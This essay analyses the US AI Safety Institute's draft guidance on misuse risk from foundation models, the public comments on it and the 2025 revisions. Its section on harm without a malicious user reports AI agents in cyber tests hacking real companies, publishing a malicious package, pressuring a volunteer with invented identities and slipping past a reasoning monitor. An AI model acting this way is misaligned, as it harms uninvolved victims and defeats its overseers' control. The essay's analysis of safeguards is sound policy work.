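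The provisions could still work in easy cases. The exact threshold for the criminal group hardly matters if a model fails the simplest puzzles or can already break into well-defended companies without help. Most of the difficulty is with models between these extremes. In 2024, a developer could hope to rule out the capability in many models with simple tests. By 2026, simple tests could no longer do this for the leading models, which had broken into real companies' systems during security tests.

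The institute also conceded that restricting physical materials might do more to prevent some attacks than any safeguard in the model. This applies much more to biological weapons than to ransomware, which requires little more than computers and a way to collect payments. The draft recommends the same practices for both, although experts are also scarcer in biological weapons, where governments and laboratories closely guard the relevant knowledge, than in cybersecurity.

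SIIA, a trade association for the software and information industry, later asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. The institute already used that word for its objectives but not for its practices.

### Harm without a malicious user

The draft's glossary repeats the legal definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the example of evading human control. But the institute limited the practices to deliberate misuse, and a note on scope excludes accidental harm to public safety. The introduction lists the danger that models may "aid deception and obfuscation", which seems to refer to helping a deceitful person rather than to a model escaping oversight.

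A model could therefore count as dual-use because people might lose control of it, but none of the 21 practices dealt directly with that possibility. Every threat profile must include a threat actor, and the draft treats the model as the actor's tool. There were reasons to limit the scope, since the subject was already large and criminals and spies are more familiar than models that act on their own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, accepted the focus on misuse but wrote in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that later guidance should cover accidents and misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions.

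Two years later, several security tests went wrong in ways that fall into this gap. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems without authorisation. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

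In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped once it concluded they were real.

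Nobody in these tests wanted to harm the victims. The testers had told the models to attack a fictional target. Under the institute's definition this is not misuse, even though the models used the same skills that the criminal group would want.

Anthropic at first leaned towards attributing the incidents to a badly configured test. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September the company had changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model generally continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way about whether they were in a simulation, and had been reckless in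 pursuing their task. It still believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

Other cases are harder to blame on one company's mistake. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

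At OpenAI, the models broke through the isolation themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents working on separate tasks used an internal software store as a message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents were stuck on problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and were looking for the answers elsewhere. The company wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and that Meta had reported a break-in of its own. Kerns' *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini also entered three companies' systems during an outside firm's test.

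The 2024 draft would have helped only a little in these cases. A developer that measured hacking ability for the criminal group's profile would have learned that the model was dangerous. But the impact assessment compares the model with the attacker's other tools, and these cases had no attacker. The practices on theft deal with people gaining access to the weights and don't cover a model escaping. The rule on release has no effect on a model that does its damage during testing. The advice on incident reports refers to verified cases of misuse, so a developer could leave these incidents out.

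The advice on measurement could even have increased the danger. The institute wanted realistic tests of models equipped with good tools, and extra access for red teams that had less time than an attacker. These are sound ways to find out what criminals could do, but no practice under the objective covers sealing off the test environment or watching the model while it works. The objective includes "avoiding any harm" from measuring dangerous activities, though its examples of such harm involve volatile substances, intimate images and injury to real people. Blaming the institute too heavily for this omission in 2024 would be unfair, since the companies running far more capable models had not dealt with the problem two years later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's security work earlier that year had overlooked evaluations, especially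 those that outside firms ran.

The rules that Anthropic then gave its outside testers are more specific than almost anything in the draft. Cyber tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each test. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable. Every prompt should state which systems are off limits, as an instruction rather than a claim about the environment. An auditor could check most of these rules without judging what level of ransomware risk is acceptable.

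Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. But another set of monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated.

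## Comments on the first draft, 2024

According to ExecutiveGov, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. This seems to be the number of people rather than submissions, since five researchers signed one submission and four signed another.

NIST (2024) took comments by email and posted the draft on regulations.gov, the US government's website for public consultations. At least 17 submissions are also available, in full or in summary, on the commenters' own websites. They come from trade associations, free-market think tanks, civil liberties groups, university researchers and nonprofits that work on catastrophic risk. This sample is self-selected, so the reasons commenters gave matter more than how many of them agreed. Organisations publish letters they want people to read, and a small developer without a policy department may never write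 one.

The Frontier Model Forum's comment (2024), which drew on its member companies' expertise, is the closest public equivalent to a joint letter from the largest developers. It is rather mild, perhaps because it had to suit every member.

### Whether measurement was good enough

Nearly everyone who discussed measurement thought it was immature. They disagreed about what developers should do until it improves.

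SIIA, which represents nearly 400 companies, wrote that there was neither technical guidance nor a formal standard for achieving the draft's objectives. It therefore asked NIST to label some practices "aspirational" and to indicate when guidance for them might follow. SIIA was worried that a voluntary practice nobody could yet carry out might become a legal duty, because lawmakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, as Colorado had done in its AI act.

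The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, made the complaint more forcefully. It said the institute had listed seven unsolved problems in one section, then written recommendations in the next that assumed they were solved. For example, the institute asked developers to assess threat profiles without telling them how to develop or rank them. The coalition wanted NIST to recommend research into the missing methods instead.

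MIRI is far more worried about advanced AI than these two groups, but it accepted most of their description. It called the state of AI risk management "extremely nascent" and asked the institute to admit where a practice was not yet feasible or reliable. A trade association asked for almost the same edit. But MIRI drew the opposite conclusion about what developers should do, arguing that it might be wrong to release a powerful model widely if they could not measure its abilities well.

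Suppose tests suggest that a model could complete between 5 and 60 per cent of the steps in a serious attack. By SIIA's reasoning, that range is too wide to hold a developer to a target based on it. By MIRI's reasoning, the developer should take the 60 per cent seriously and keep the weights private, so that it can withdraw the model if the high figure proves right. SIIA is right about compliance, since an auditor cannot fairly fail a company on a number that nobody can measure. MIRI is more convincing about the release itself, because the developer still has to decide whether to release the weights, and calling the practice aspirational does not help it decide. MIRI also suggested that developers record their forecasts and how accurate they were, which would be an easy way to learn how far to trust the next one.

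Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), described two ways a test can mislead. A model may do well on questions about weapons of mass destruction because it memorised the answers during training. Or it may have the knowledge, but its users fail to extract it or gain nothing from it. The GovAI researchers wanted developers to check their test results against uplift studies and evidence from actual use. CDT and Data & Society (2024), two nonprofits that study technology's effects on society, doubted that tests of a base model are very informative about the products built on it. For instance, researchers might measure "deception" by how often a model bluffs successfully at poker, which may have little to do with the danger in a particular application.

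The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, argued that the draft did not meet the requirements of Executive Order 14110 because it neither used existing consensus standards such as ISO 31000 nor explained how to conduct a red-team test. The complaint about red-teaming is fair, since the institute had said little about how large, long or independent the testing should be. The complaint about standards is weaker. The order called for guidelines that would promote consensus standards, which does not necessarily mean building on existing ones, and ISO 31000 does not cover how to test a model for hacking ability.

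### Open weights and the right comparison

The angriest letters were about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, Ball (2024), a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, counted 14 example safeguards in the draft's appendix. Ball found that nine were fully incompatible with open models and that a tenth seemed to advise against releasing weights. The other four apply during training, so any developer can use them.

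The AI Alliance went through the draft's objectives and proposed changes that open developers could live with:

| Objective | Difficulty for an open developer | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent theft | The weights are public anyway | Ask for secrecy only with proprietary models |
| Manage risk before release | Others can modify the model afterwards | Red-team and fine-tune it first; supply safety tools and user guides |
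| Monitor and respond | The developer does not control the copies | Collect feedback on harmful outputs; reward people who report weaknesses |
| Report incidents | The developer may never hear of them | Use structured feedback, as well as press and social media reports |

The proposals for after release depend on somebody reporting a problem. They might work for hate speech that offends an ordinary user, but a criminal group that runs its own copy of a model to find software flaws has no reason to report anything.

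Several commenters also wanted the institute to adopt marginal risk as its measure. On 30 July 2024, four days after the draft came out, NTIA recommended weighing the marginal risks and benefits of open models. Critics saw a contradiction, since both agencies belong to the Commerce Department. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2024), a lawyer at the technology policy think tank, called the two positions irreconcilable and asked for separate guidance on open and closed models. Jung also wrote that the draft mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote on its last page, but under practice 2.1 developers weigh a model's benefits when they set their thresholds. The criticism applies better to the release practices, which discussed the dangers of open weights at length and hardly mentioned their advantages.

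Part of this dispute was about the term "marginal risk." The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that practice 1.2 already told developers to compare the help a model would give an attacker with the attacker's other resources. It asked the institute to clarify whether this comparison meant marginal risk.

Princeton CITP (2024), a letter from four researchers at the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, asked for a bigger change: making the release decision itself depend on marginal risk, with already released models included in the baseline. If a new model added little danger, its developer could release it and help defenders prepare, instead of delaying it. One weakness of this proposal, common to comparisons with recent models, is that the baseline rises with every release.

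The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) preferred rules based on harms that had already occurred, with NTIA's test as its second choice. That test requires that open release make a difference compared with closed release, that the risk be greater than with other technologies or AI models, and that it go beyond what generally available models already pose. NTIA had acknowledged that the evidence made such risks difficult to assess.

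With so little evidence, the result depends largely on who has to prove what. Stanford HAI's *Response to U.S. AI Safety Institute's Request for Comment* (2024) asked the institute to affirm that its guidance should not dissuade developers from open release unless there was evidence of marginal risk. MIRI would put the burden of proof on the developer of a powerful model and have the developer prefer a form of release that it can reverse. MIRI's rule will seem safer to people who think current tests miss a lot of risk, and wasteful to those who think the tests exaggerate it.

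Schuett and colleagues gave the most careful reply to the advocates of open models. They agreed that open models support research and outside scrutiny and make control less concentrated, and that NIST should treat developers of these models differently. But they pointed out that users can remove the safeguards, and that the developer can neither recall the weights nor keep them from terrorists. They therefore recommended that open developers consider alternatives, assess risks more extensively and decide against publishing a model that is more capable than all existing ones. An advantage of the last rule is that a developer only has to rank models, without estimating harm. But the rule would stop applying as soon as a rival released a slightly more capable closed model, even if both models were dangerous.

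Ball added that no major security incident up to then had occurred only because of an open model. This was useful evidence about the models of 2024, but weaker evidence about more capable successors. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, made the more practical suggestion that NIST define "gradients of access", from a chat window through further training to a full download, and describe the risks at each step. SIIA also described such a scale, and both sides could use it without first agreeing on how much access a developer should give.

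### Who should carry the duty

SIIA, the AI Alliance and the Chamber all complained that the draft put almost all the responsibility on the company that first develops a model. The AI Alliance noted that summarising a restaurant's lunch menu carries a different risk from summarising a terrorist organisation's threats, although the technical task is the same. The original developer cannot foresee every use, while the company that builds a product with the model knows what the product is for. ICLE applied a principle from the economics of law that assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It also wrote as though the draft proposed a liability regime. The draft was only voluntary guidance, although SIIA's concern about Colorado shows how such guidance might later affect liability.

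Schuett and colleagues wanted the guidance to keep its focus on the original developer and thought the developer should do more about downstream companies. For example, the developer could limit how these companies modify the model, set up a channel for both sides to report misuse, and choose cloud providers that check who is renting large amounts of computing power. CDT and Data & Society wanted developers to warn downstream companies that safeguards may fail once somebody adapts the model.

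The Princeton researchers argued that many of the best defences lie outside the AI industry, at the places where attacks arrive. For disinformation that is usually a social media platform, and for hacking it may be the code that runs critical infrastructure. They proposed that developers give the maintainers of such code early access to a new model, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Developers could also give platforms private tools to detect AI-written text. Sharing responsibility in this way would mean more work for the original developer, which the trade associations probably did not intend.

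### Thresholds and safety cases

Schuett and colleagues thought developers' risk estimates were still too unreliable to determine whether to release a model. They proposed "capability thresholds", which concern what a model can do and whether the developer has adequate safeguards. To guard against a criminal group using a model for ransomware, for example, a developer might decide in advance that a model that can exploit 20 of 100 unpublished software flaws needs stronger protection before release. Testers can measure this directly, but nobody can count how many ransomware victims a model will create.

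The choice of 20 still needs an explanation. Schuett and colleagues suggested that developers derive the number from risk thresholds, threat models and uplift studies. This still involves guesswork, but developers do it before the test, when there is less pressure to explain away a bad result.

MIRI wanted thresholds stated as probabilities, such as a promise not to deploy a model in a way that creates more than a one in 1,000 chance of killing over 1,000 people. It also wanted outside experts to at least review the thresholds, and ideally to set or approve them, because a company that chooses its own limit can choose a convenient one. MIRI admitted that there was no good method for telling whether a developer had exceeded such a threshold. The record of past releases would not be enough either, because 95 per cent confidence that the chance was below one in 1,000 would require about 3,000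 comparable releases without a disaster.

The letters from Schuett and colleagues and from MIRI both recommended safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and aircraft. Schuett and colleagues recommended one before the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110. An early version could make two claims, which critics could then dispute separately: that a model below certain capability thresholds would not pose an unacceptable risk, and that the model in question is below them. MIRI wanted an independent party to assess the safety case for the most severe risks, and warned against letting weak arguments become the norm.

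SIIA called an organisation's own risk tolerance "subjective" and expected people to read "managing" risk as reducing it to zero, which is especially hard for developers of open models. CDT and Data & Society also disliked the vagueness, but they asked NIST to explain how developers should set a tolerance and to press them to be more open about how they did so. If SIIA's members are afraid of being held to a standard of zero risk, a published figure with reasons would protect them better than an undefined tolerance.

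### Timing, tools and agents

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed rearranging the seven objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. It also wanted a separate objective for responding to misuse, which the draft had combined with collecting information about it. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) likewise asked for a roadmap showing when to take each step. The Chamber's call for an "entire AI life cycle approach" was a request to include more companies rather than to put the steps in order.

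IAPS's other main request was that developers measure a model both on its own and with its "available affordances", such as outside tools and the software that lets it work through a task in steps. This would change the test results. For example, a model might find a working attack on 8 per cent of its attempts. With the same weights and a program that checks each attempt automatically, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed about 57 per cent of the time.

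The Princeton researchers pointed out that better task-specific tools and more computing power at the time of use might raise offensive ability as much as a new generation of models would. A developer that tests with the tools available on release day may therefore find its result out of date months later, even if it has changed nothing. IAPS's proposal is still better than testing a model without tools, but the result should be treated as valid only for a set period.

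The draft also said little about agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal through many actions with little instruction. The Princeton letter asked developers to build test environments for offensive agents and share them with independent researchers. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) warned that misuse could cascade through networks of agents. Schuett and colleagues explained that this makes monitoring harder because the output of any one agent may look harmless. They suggested monitoring the changes agents make to their surroundings, and giving agents identifiers to present to the services they use. Two years later, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an internal software store before breaking into Hugging Face. Nobody was misusing them, but monitoring agents one at a time has the same weakness whether or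 not someone is misusing them.

### Incidents and what to publish

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for a mechanism to report misuse after release. The draft already included a practice on this but let developers decide which cases counted. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to include near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but did not. For example, in a later UK AISI test, a volunteer refused malicious code from an agent. Nobody was hurt, but the attempt was still well worth knowing about. Schuett and colleagues also wanted developers to tell the government in advance about any model that would make hackers much more capable, so that the government could strengthen its defences.

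Commenters disagreed more about whether developers should publish their documentation on misuse. The Chamber asked NIST to make clear that they need not. SIIA feared that reports could create legal liability and guide attackers. MIRI wanted the documentation to be public by default, except for dangerous details, which developers could share with a limited group such as regulators and auditors.

The Frontier Model Forum's position was closer to MIRI's than to the Chamber's. It proposed publishing some test questions and keeping others secret, partly because a future model might otherwise learn the answers during training. Outsiders could then see what kind of test the developer used, but someone independent would need to confirm that the hidden questions were equally good. The liability argument is the weakest of these objections, since the public also has reason to see a report that would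 reveal poor safeguards to a court.

### Privacy and discrimination

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) wanted the institute to treat privacy and bias as part of misuse risk. Its best example was an attacker who extracts personal information from a model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker already knows some facts about a person and uses the model to infer a sensitive one.

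Developers can reduce both dangers by adding random noise. According to EPIC, noise in the training data protects better against attribute inference than against membership inference, while noise in certain steps of the training process does the reverse. Noise in the finished weights may protect against both but make the model much less accurate. EPIC therefore asked for privacy recommendations under all seven objectives. It also objected that the draft tolerated some safeguards that reduce users' privacy.

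CDT and Data & Society argued that leaving out bias would signal to developers that harm to marginalised groups mattered less. They cited an estimate that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online were intimate depictions made without consent, and noted that this abuse falls disproportionately on women and LGBTQ people. Safeguards can also do harm, for example when automatic filters for training data remove images of LGBTQ people more often than images of other people.

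The Frontier Model Forum's comments on marginal risk contained the best argument for treating biological weapons and discrimination separately. For biological weapons, it makes sense to ask how much a model adds to what people can already find online. For discrimination, whether the system is biased at all matters more than whether it is worse than an older one. One document could contain both measures, but developers would need different tests and thresholds for them.

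Some of these harms belonged in the draft under the institute's own definition, since someone who extracts medical details from a model is deliberately misusing it. A hiring tool that unintentionally favours men is a different problem, and NIST had other guidance for it. In the next round, CDT (2025) accepted a narrower document and welcomed the institute's clearer statement of its limited scope.

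### What an editor could fix

Many of the requests could be met by redrafting, without waiting for better science. Schuett and colleagues noticed that the institute used "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" without defining either, and in one place applied "risk threshold" to the risk of theft. It also switched between "capabilities of concern" and "dangerous capabilities". MIRI and the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit, asked it to specify who should read each piece of documentation. The new order of objectives and the sentence on marginal risk also belong in this group. The institute did take up some requests. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) confirmed that it had done so on the question of timing.

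Rewording the draft would not have resolved other objections. Some practices depend on turning a test score into a number of victims, and labelling them "aspirational" would have been accurate but would not have made them feasible. Open developers objected for a different reason. They cannot monitor their users or withdraw a model, as closed developers can today, and no scientific progress now in sight would change that.

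Some requests involved both an easy edit and an unsolved problem, most clearly those about the definition of a dual-use foundation model. ICLE wanted to abandon the category because almost any useful technology can also do harm. Schuett and colleagues wanted to keep it but make it more precise. They estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the more technical parts of the definition, such as having tens of billions of parameters. Excluding narrow models, such as those trained only on biological sequences, left about 120. They believed that few of these, if any, posed a serious risk at the time. NIST could exclude image-only models by adding one sentence, but to decide which of the remaining models performed well enough at dangerous tasks to count, it would have needed the tests that the commenters agreed were immature.

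## What NIST changed in the second draft, January 2025

NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025, five days before the new administration revoked the executive order behind it. Readers had until 15 March to comment. Excluding endnotes, the draft grew from about 20 pages to nearly 60, with 33 of them in three new appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute kept its seven objectives but loosened several of the practices under them. It also added a lot of advice on how to test a model and cut some of the instructions on when the results should stop a developer from proceeding.

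### The two texts side by side

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk (2.1) | Define a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities with mitigations; consider the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Third objective | Manage the risk of "model theft" | Protect the model from unauthorised access "(if necessary)" |
| Halting development (3.2) | Adjust or halt until the risk of theft is within the thresholds | Adjust or halt after learning of an increased risk, until it is "adequately managed" |
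| Red teams (4.2) | Rely on outside experts who are meaningfully independent | Choose a team that can succeed; independence is one factor |
| Life of red-team results (4.2) | State the period they cover | Consider what may become public about ways around safeguards |
| Evidence that safeguards work | "Reliable" evidence before relying on them | Evidence before relying on them |
| Risky deployments (5.3) | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
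| Recipients of detailed information (7.2) | Independent people who can publicise failings | Other developers and companies in the supply chain, as appropriate |

In 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gave its firmest advice on thresholds, halting development, independent red teams and release. The second draft kept only the advice on halting development in a recognisable form.

The biggest loss in the second draft is the risk threshold. Under the 2024 draft, a developer worried about a ransomware group would have set and recorded a limit, such as $5 million a year in extra damage. Under the new practice 2.1, the same developer names the capability of concern, finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and plans mitigations such as checking users' identities and monitoring their accounts. This is easier to carry out, because a developer can test for a capability and confirm that a safeguard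 is running. But the plan sets no test result that would count as a failure. The developer should explain why its mitigations are adequate, and it can revise that explanation after seeing the test results.

Under practice 5.3, the developer still documents that a deployment's risks were within its "risk tolerances". But none of the practices include writing those tolerances down beforehand, and the glossary doesn't define the term.

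The second draft also redefined the margin of safety. In the first draft, it was the difference between a model's estimated risk and the most risk the developer would accept, so an estimate of $3 million and a limit of $5 million gave a margin of $2 million. In the second draft, it is the difference between the estimated risk and the actual risk after release. A developer can't set this margin because it doesn't know the actual risk, and the margin alone doesn't show whether to release the model.

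The second draft keeps the advice on halting but no longer numbers it. A developer should still build a model that depends on secrecy only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access. However, it no longer has to compare that risk with a threshold before each more dangerous model. The advice to adjust or halt now applies when the developer is made aware of an increased risk, which would seldom happen at a company that rarely tests its own security.

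Under the first draft, a developer was supposed to confirm that a well-resourced red team had failed to misuse its model before concluding that criminals probably couldn't. Under the second, the developer evaluates whether such a team can succeed, and considers the team's independence along with its expertise, diversity of perspectives and incentives. This change is defensible, since a skilled in-house team will find more weaknesses than an independent but inexperienced one, and qualified outsiders are scarce. But a developer can now use only its own staff for red-teaming and still follow the guidance.

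Dropping "canceled" from practice 5.3 is probably the least important change, because a developer can delay a model forever. But it looks deliberate, because the institute made a similar change in the appendix on safeguards. In 2024 it wrote there that it may be appropriate to "not develop the model at all", and in 2025 it replaced this with delaying development.

Some of the advice became more demanding. Under the second draft, developers should test a model during training, after training and again inside a finished product. They should let the public as well as employees report misuse, and publish the results of tests done after release, not only those done before it. The glossary now also covers threat profiles and proxy models, and its entry on misuse risk explains what "risk" means.

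### Which requests the changes match

NIST credited its commenters as a group and listed five themes: testing, the two domain appendices, marginal risk, open models and the supply chain. It did not link any change to a particular letter. An ISO committee must respond to every comment, but here a reader can only compare the requests with the new text. A match doesn't prove that a letter caused a change, because several groups may have asked for the same thing or NIST may already have planned it.

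Some of the closest matches between comments and revisions concern open models. The AI Alliance had asked for secrecy only for proprietary models, and the institute added "(if necessary)" to the objective on unauthorised access. The Alliance had also proposed collecting feedback on harmful outputs, and the second draft suggests a feedback mechanism for models whose weights are available. The Alliance later wrote that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". That may well be right, but other commenters had also asked for better treatment of open models.

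The second draft's scope section states that the guidelines apply to marginal risk, meaning the additional or novel risk a model introduces. Commenters had asked for this change, some of them by pointing to NTIA's report on open weights, which came out four days after the first draft. The endnote to the new sentence cites the same report, which is better evidence of where the idea came from than a similarity between the comments and the new text. The idea could therefore have reached the institute through the comment letters, from another part of the Commerce Department, or both.

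SIIA, the AI Alliance and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had complained that the first draft left nearly all the work to the original developer. The institute responded, if that is what it was doing, with a new section on eight groups:

- companies that provide computing power
- platforms that host models
- companies that adapt models, build applications or deploy them
- app stores and other distribution platforms
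- outside evaluators and auditors
- academics and other external researchers
- government agencies
- users and the public

The section mostly lists things these groups "can" do. For instance, hosting platforms can adopt terms of service against misuse, and users can report misuse. Original developers remain the main audience. Schuett and colleagues had wanted developers to choose cloud providers that check who is renting large amounts of computing power, but the entry on computing providers covers only protecting models from intruders.

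SIIA had asked for practices that lacked technical guidance to be labeled "aspirational." The institute had used that word for its objectives, but it deleted the word and acknowledged in a new footnote that science may not yet allow developers to meet some objectives in full. In those cases, following the practices may only bring a developer closer to the objective. The footnote doesn't name these objectives, so developers still can't tell which practices are out of reach or when guidance on them might follow.

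The institute adopted other requests in part. IAPS had proposed rearranging the objectives along a model's life cycle. The institute kept the same seven objectives but added a diagram that places them at stages of the life cycle. Schuett and colleagues had wanted thresholds based on what a model can do. Practice 2.1 now starts from capabilities, as they suggested, but does not include the thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation had warned about misuse cascading through networks of agents. The new cyber appendix discusses agents that carry out several steps of an attack, but it does not cover cascading misuse.

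MIRI had the least success on the issues it cared about most. It had asked for thresholds stated as probabilities and reviewed by outside experts, but NIST removed the thresholds altogether. Accidents also stayed out of scope, although the chemical and biological appendix invites developers to consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. The second draft does say that developers should compare past risk predictions with what happened, which closely matches MIRI's suggestion that they record how accurate their forecasts were.

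Commenters who wanted more discretion for developers got more of what they asked for than those who wanted firmer limits. The trade associations and open-model advocates may have persuaded the institute. It may also have expected less support for firm guidance after the November 2024 presidential election, or concluded on its own that nobody could measure risk well enough to set a threshold.

### The baseline in a marginal-risk estimate

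The U.S. AI Safety Institute had already told developers in 2024 to compare a model with an attacker's other resources, including other models. Naming the idea and putting it in the scope section made it more important, because the choice of comparison now affects whether the guidelines apply at all. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

added damage = number of attacks × damage per successful attack × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

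Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks a year, each successful attack does $5 million of damage, and a new model would raise the success rate from 2 to 3 per cent. Successful attacks would rise from four to six a year, and annual damage would rise by $10 million, from $20 million to $30 million.

If a rival's model is already on the market and has raised the success rate to 2.8 per cent, the new model adds only 0.2 percentage points, or $2 million a year. Six attacks still succeed and the victims still lose $30 million. A developer that accepts up to $5 million of added damage would therefore reject the model under the first baseline but accept it under the second.

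Both baselines are reasonable. The first shows how much the new model could do for criminals who have no other AI, and the second shows how much would change on the day of its release. In practice 1.3, the U.S. AI Safety Institute favoured the second by counting existing models among the tools already available to attackers, but it did not specify which models count. A rival's model might be open only to vetted customers, or have safeguards that stop most criminals. If half the attackers could use it, a fair baseline might be 2.4 per cent, and the new model would add $6 million and fail.

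Even with better records, settling the matter would take years. At a success rate of 2 per cent, 200 attacks a year produce four successes on average, but chance alone moves the number by about two in either direction. At 2.8 per cent, the average is 5.6. If the attacks were independent and nothing else changed, an observer would need about six years of complete data to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence, and the models would be long out of date by then.

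The baseline can also fall. If the rival withdraws its model, the success rate without the new model drops from 2.8 per cent back to 2 per cent, and the new model's contribution rises from $2 million to $10 million. A developer that relied on the $2 million estimate when it published the weights can no longer restrict access, as it could have if it had offered the model only through its own servers.

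### A common description for tests

In Appendix C, the institute sorts tests by five characteristics that testers can use to describe what they did. The characteristics are shown here for two examples, a hacking puzzle that a model tries to solve alone and a study in which novices use a model's advice to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure.

| Characteristic | The options | Hacking puzzle | Laboratory study |
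|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Written questions, questions with tools, a computer system, conversation with people, physical work, a simulation | A computer system | Physical work |
| Grading | A known answer, an expert's rubric, an effect on the environment | Whether the model captures the hidden data | Whether the procedure works |
| Human involvement | The model alone, or a person with the model | The model alone | A person with the model |
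| Conclusion | Absolute ability, or ability relative to another model or to people | Relative | Possibly absolute |
| Closeness to real misuse | Close match, safe substitute, one step of the misuse, similar skills, an easier task | Similar skills | Safe substitute |

The fourth characteristic prevents the common mistake of treating a test score as the probability that an attack will succeed. A model that solves 70 per cent of a set of puzzles does not have a 70 per cent chance of breaking into a company. But if an older model solved 40 per cent, the higher score is evidence that the new one is better at hacking. A developer that knows how criminals have used the older model can then make a rough guess about the new one.

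The second draft, like the first, treats easy tests as much better at ruling out a danger than at proving one. The institute applied the same reasoning to single steps, since a model that does badly at one step is unlikely to complete the whole chain. This works less well for a model that assists a person than for one acting alone, because a skilled criminal may do the difficult step personally and use the model for the rest.

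The scheme helps with two of the signs of readiness, stable terms and repeatable tests, because two laboratories that describe their work this way can see whether they ran the same kind of test. They could still get different results if one wrote better prompts. The appendix sets no minimum number of runs or passing score, and the institute expected the characteristics to change as the science developed.

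### Chemical and biological misuse

Appendix D divides the work between companies and the government. Developers know what their models can do, while officials know more about who might want a weapon, what such people have tried and where they failed. The institute therefore suggested that agencies give developers threat profiles. This seems sensible, but it makes assessments harder to check, since outside auditors might not be allowed to see the underlying information.

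The institute described three profiles of attackers who don't work for a state: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers then consider which barriers the model might lower. Technical barriers include the skills that people usually learn in a laboratory. Operational barriers include equipment, money and suppliers who check their customers. The institute also listed motivational barriers, which a model might lower by making a difficult project look manageable or by sparing someone the need to recruit a partner who could report them.

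Developers can decide which scenarios to study in detail by considering how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do, and how likely the model is to get the attacker past a barrier. Removing one barrier may change very little if others remain, as when an attacker has excellent instructions but no laboratory.

The institute described four kinds of test, in roughly rising order of realism and cost:

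- Automated benchmarks put hundreds or thousands of questions to the model.
- Assistant tasks ask it for usable guidance on a specific piece of work.
- In expert assessments, specialists question the model and judge its answers.
- Uplift studies measure what people can achieve with the model's help.

By January 2025, leading models often matched human experts on the easiest questions, which made those questions much less useful. High scores no longer distinguished one model from another, and low scores, which were still informative, had become rare.

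Uplift studies usually give better evidence, and the institute devoted most of its design advice to them. NIST returned to the subject in separate guidance in 2026. Testers should measure participants' skills with a first-day test rather than ask them how good they are. They should keep the two groups from sharing information, give people time to learn how to use the model, and allow several attempts, since participants often improve a lot after an early failure. They should also look closely at the best performers. If three of 50 novices reach the level of an expert using a model and the other 47 gain nothing, the average hardly changes, even though those three are the main concern.

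The institute wanted studies large enough to rule out a worrying effect, but did not define "worrying". If about a quarter of novices succeed at a task, a study needs roughly 150 people in each group to reduce the margin of error to ten percentage points. A developer would need 300 people in a laboratory, possibly for weeks, and would still miss an effect of five points.

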